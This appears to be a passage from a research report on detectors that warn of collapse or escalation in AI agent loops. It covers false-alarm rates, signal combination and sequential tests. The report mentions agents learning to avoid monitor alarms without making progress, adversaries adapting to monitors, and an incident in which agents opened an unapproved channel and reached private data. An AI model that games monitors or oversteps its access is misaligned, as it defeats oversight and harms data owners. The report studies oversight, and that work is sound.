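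The first dataset contained two-hour segments of American market data. Sixteen came from two crises (the collapse of a volatility fund in February 2018 and the Covid trading halts of March 2020), and 38 came from other periods. The second simulated a film recommender using the past ratings of 40,339 people. The recommender had 50 steps to recover films that a person was known to like, and failure to do so counted as collapse.

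No detector qualified on either dataset. The table shows the most informative results.

| Dataset | Detector | Alarms in healthy cases | Alarms in collapse cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markets | Autocorrelation | 5 of 38 (13.2%) | 1 of 16 (6.3%) |
| Markets | Permutation entropy | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| Markets | Mullett's | 0 of 38 | 0 of 16 |
| Recommender | Matrix profile | 1.4% of 4,755 | 11.1% of 35,584 |
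| Recommender | Mullett's | 0 of 4,755 | 0 of 35,584 |

On the market data, autocorrelation and permutation entropy raised alarms more often in healthy segments than in the two crises. With so few crises, this could be chance, but it is not evidence that the signals work.

Mullett's three signals moved in the predicted direction on the recommender data, but only slightly. He reports a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.10 for the growth of disturbances, 0.08 for persistence and −0.17 for diversity. If the values follow bell curves, a detector that used diversity alone would catch about 7 percent of collapses at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, while random alarms at the same rate would catch 5 percent.

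The pattern also depended on the length of the simulation. With 40 steps, the first signal moved in the wrong direction (−0.21). With 60 steps, it moved in the right direction and was stronger (0.33), but the other two signals were indistinguishable from zero.

The evidence on language models is even thinner. Mullett calculated all three signals from average perplexities he read off the published charts of Shumailov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment. The signals moved as predicted, but every run in that experiment deteriorated, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. His measure of diversity also reflected how closely the five runs agreed, not how varied their text was.

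Mullett founded a company that has applied for a patent on related monitoring methods. This makes his report that his own detector failed more credible, but his more favourable interpretation of the three signals needs independent confirmation.

### Did the narrow band decide the result?

The band was hard to hit on the market data because there were only 38 healthy segments. One false alarm is a rate of 2.6 percent and three are 7.9 percent, so a detector had to raise exactly two. If the segments were independent, a detector with an underlying false alarm rate of 5 percent would do this only about 28 percent of the time, although trying several settings gives it more chances. Mullett acknowledges the problem and relies mainly on the recommender data. When he widened the band to between 2 and 8 percent, one autocorrelation detector qualified on one-hour market segments.

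The recommender data had enough healthy cases, but the detectors' settings were sometimes far apart. In the 40-step version, one setting of the variance detector raised 3,559 more false alarms among 6,562 healthy users than the neighbouring setting did. A setting between the two might have fallen within the band.

The lower limit is also questionable, because it rejects a detector for raising too few false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) instead treats the false alarm budget as a ceiling and looks for the highest sensitivity within that budget. Under a 7 percent ceiling, matrix profile would have qualified on the recommender data. So would a looser version of Mullett's detector, which caught 7.5 percent of collapses and raised false alarms in 0.23 percent of healthy cases.

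The band is therefore why no detector qualified on the recommender data, but the detectors were weak regardless. Two detectors would qualify under a ceiling instead, and both missed about nine in ten collapses. At a base rate of 1 percent, only about 8 percent of matrix profile's alarms would be correct.

### What a second signal adds

Combining signals works well if they make different mistakes. The table shows the effect of adding a second, equally good detector to the earlier one with 80 percent sensitivity and 5 percent false alarms, again at a base rate of 1 percent.

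| Rule | Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80% | 5% | 14% |
| Both must fire, independent errors | 64% | 0.25% | 72% |
| Both must fire, half of the false alarms shared | 72% | 2.5% | 23% |
| Either may fire, independent errors | 96% | 9.75% | 9% |

When the two signals share half of their false alarms, most of the improvement in precision disappears. If they always fired together, the second would add nothing. On the market data, Mullett's detector at its loosest setting and the autocorrelation detector each flagged 9 healthy segments and 3 crisis segments. Mullett describes their alarms as equivalent.

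Many of the signals for agent loops are likely to raise false alarms together. Distinct word sequences, embedding distance and entropy can all fall when a loop settles on a good answer, so alarms from all three may be only one piece of evidence. A record of new accounts and machines is more likely to add evidence because it comes from a different source. Signals computed only from what the agent reports also face the limit that Guo and colleagues proved for evidence visible to the agent.

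Requiring signals to agree also lowers sensitivity. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that demanding more matches reduces correct alarms as well as false ones. Mullett's main setting, which required three extreme signals in three consecutive windows, never raised an alarm.

### Why the threshold must come first

After an incident, an operator can nearly always find a signal that would have warned of it. If someone tries 20 unrelated detectors that each fire at random in 5 percent of windows, the chance that at least one fired just before the incident is 64 percent. Trying many settings of one detector creates a similar problem, since *Early warning signals* (2013) notes that the window length and the method of removing trends can change how well autocorrelation works. The operator should therefore fix the signal, window, threshold and rule for combining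 alarms before the run, then test them on runs that were not used to choose them.

The best threshold also depends on costs. If an unnecessary pause costs $100 and a missed escalation costs $100,000, pausing is worthwhile whenever the probability of escalation exceeds about 0.1 percent, assuming the pause prevents it. A detector would then be valuable even if only 14 percent of its alarms were correct.

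However, a fixed threshold can become a target. If an outer loop discards every agent that triggers a repetition alarm, it will favour agents that avoid the alarm, whether or not they make progress. Chen and colleagues' training had this effect when it nearly eliminated repeated calls but left the success rate almost unchanged. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) analyses the harder case of an adversary that adapts to everything the monitor has observed. An operator can reduce the problem by keeping some signals out of training and selection.

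### Checking after every cycle

An ordinary statistical test allows a 5 percent chance of a false alarm for one look at the data. A monitor that repeats the test after every reading has many more chances to raise one. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured this on streams of 1,200 scored texts. A model acting as judge repeatedly scored a fixed set of human-labelled texts, so any drift in those scores had to come from the judge. Repeating the usual test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of the streams where nothing had changed.

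A sequential test avoids this by accumulating evidence in a way that allows constant checking. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, before each reading, bets that the system has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler's expected wealth stays at $1. The chance that the gambler's actual wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Raising an alarm at $20 therefore keeps the chance of a false alarm during the whole run at or below 5 percent.

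Li's sequential test raised false alarms in 3 percent of unchanged streams, but the low rate came with slower detection. It typically needed 120 texts to detect a large artificial change in the judge and 498 to detect a subtle one caused by a real change of model version.

*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) gives a simple formula for this delay:

expected readings until an alarm ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ μ

Here α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, and μ is the average evidence per reading after the change, in nats. With α at 1 percent and μ at 0.05, the delay is about 92 readings. For bell-curve readings whose average shifts by d standard deviations, μ is d²/2, which gives these delays:

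| Shift in standard deviations | α = 5% | α = 1% | α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 0.32 | 60 | 92 | 138 |
| 0.1 | 599 | 921 | 1,382 |

Cutting the permitted false alarm rate from 5 to 1 percent increases the detection delay by about half. A shift about a third as large takes ten times as long to detect. Small changes are therefore hard to catch in a loop that gives one reading per cycle. For a warning to come within two readings, the shift must be about 1.7 standard deviations, even at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

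In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) applied sequential testing to agents. They took a model's score for each step and set the alarm threshold using earlier runs that had succeeded. On one set of questions, with a permitted false alarm rate of 40 percent, their method caught 78 percent of failing runs and stopped 31 percent of successful ones. Using the raw scores instead caught 84 percent of failing runs but stopped 60 percent of successful ones.

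Stopping suspicious runs early can have little practical benefit. On a set of mathematics problems, it used 84 percent of the tokens and kept 86 percent of the correct answers. Skipping a random 14 percent of the problems would have done almost as well. The method also assumes that new runs resemble the earlier ones.

### Has anyone validated a detector of escalation?

No public study appears to have validated a detector that warns of escalation, rather than collapse, in an agent loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes checking whether each gain in an AI system's research ability becomes more effective at producing the next, but this proposal is theoretical and has no measured sensitivity or false alarm rate.

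The closest tested work is on grokking, in which a small model that has memorised its training examples suddenly starts to solve new ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that ordinary training scores don't predict this, but that a geometric measure of the training process rose 600 to 1,600 steps before the change on simple arithmetic tasks. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) also tries to predict when abilities will appear during training. These studies suggest that a sudden gain can have earlier signs inside a model, but they don't cover agents that gain tools, accounts or machines.

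These studies can also have small samples. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested its detector on five runs with grokking and twelve without. Lower thresholds gave earlier warnings but more false alarms. A detector that raises no false alarms in twelve healthy runs could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5 percent would take 59 healthy runs without a false alarm.

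A record of acquisitions might give useful lead time. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents opened an unapproved channel on 8 July and reached private data on 11 July, so an alarm on the channel would have given about three days' warning. But this is one incident, chosen because it ended badly. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) warns that studying only systems that collapsed can make chance patterns look like warnings. Nobody can calculate the false alarm rate without knowing how often agents open such channels and then do nothing harmful.

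A proper test would also need about 60 escalating runs to measure a sensitivity near 80 percent to within 10 percentage points. Researchers could create these runs in sealed simulations by leaving passwords and unused machines for agents to find. They could also create healthy runs in which using new accounts is part of the task.
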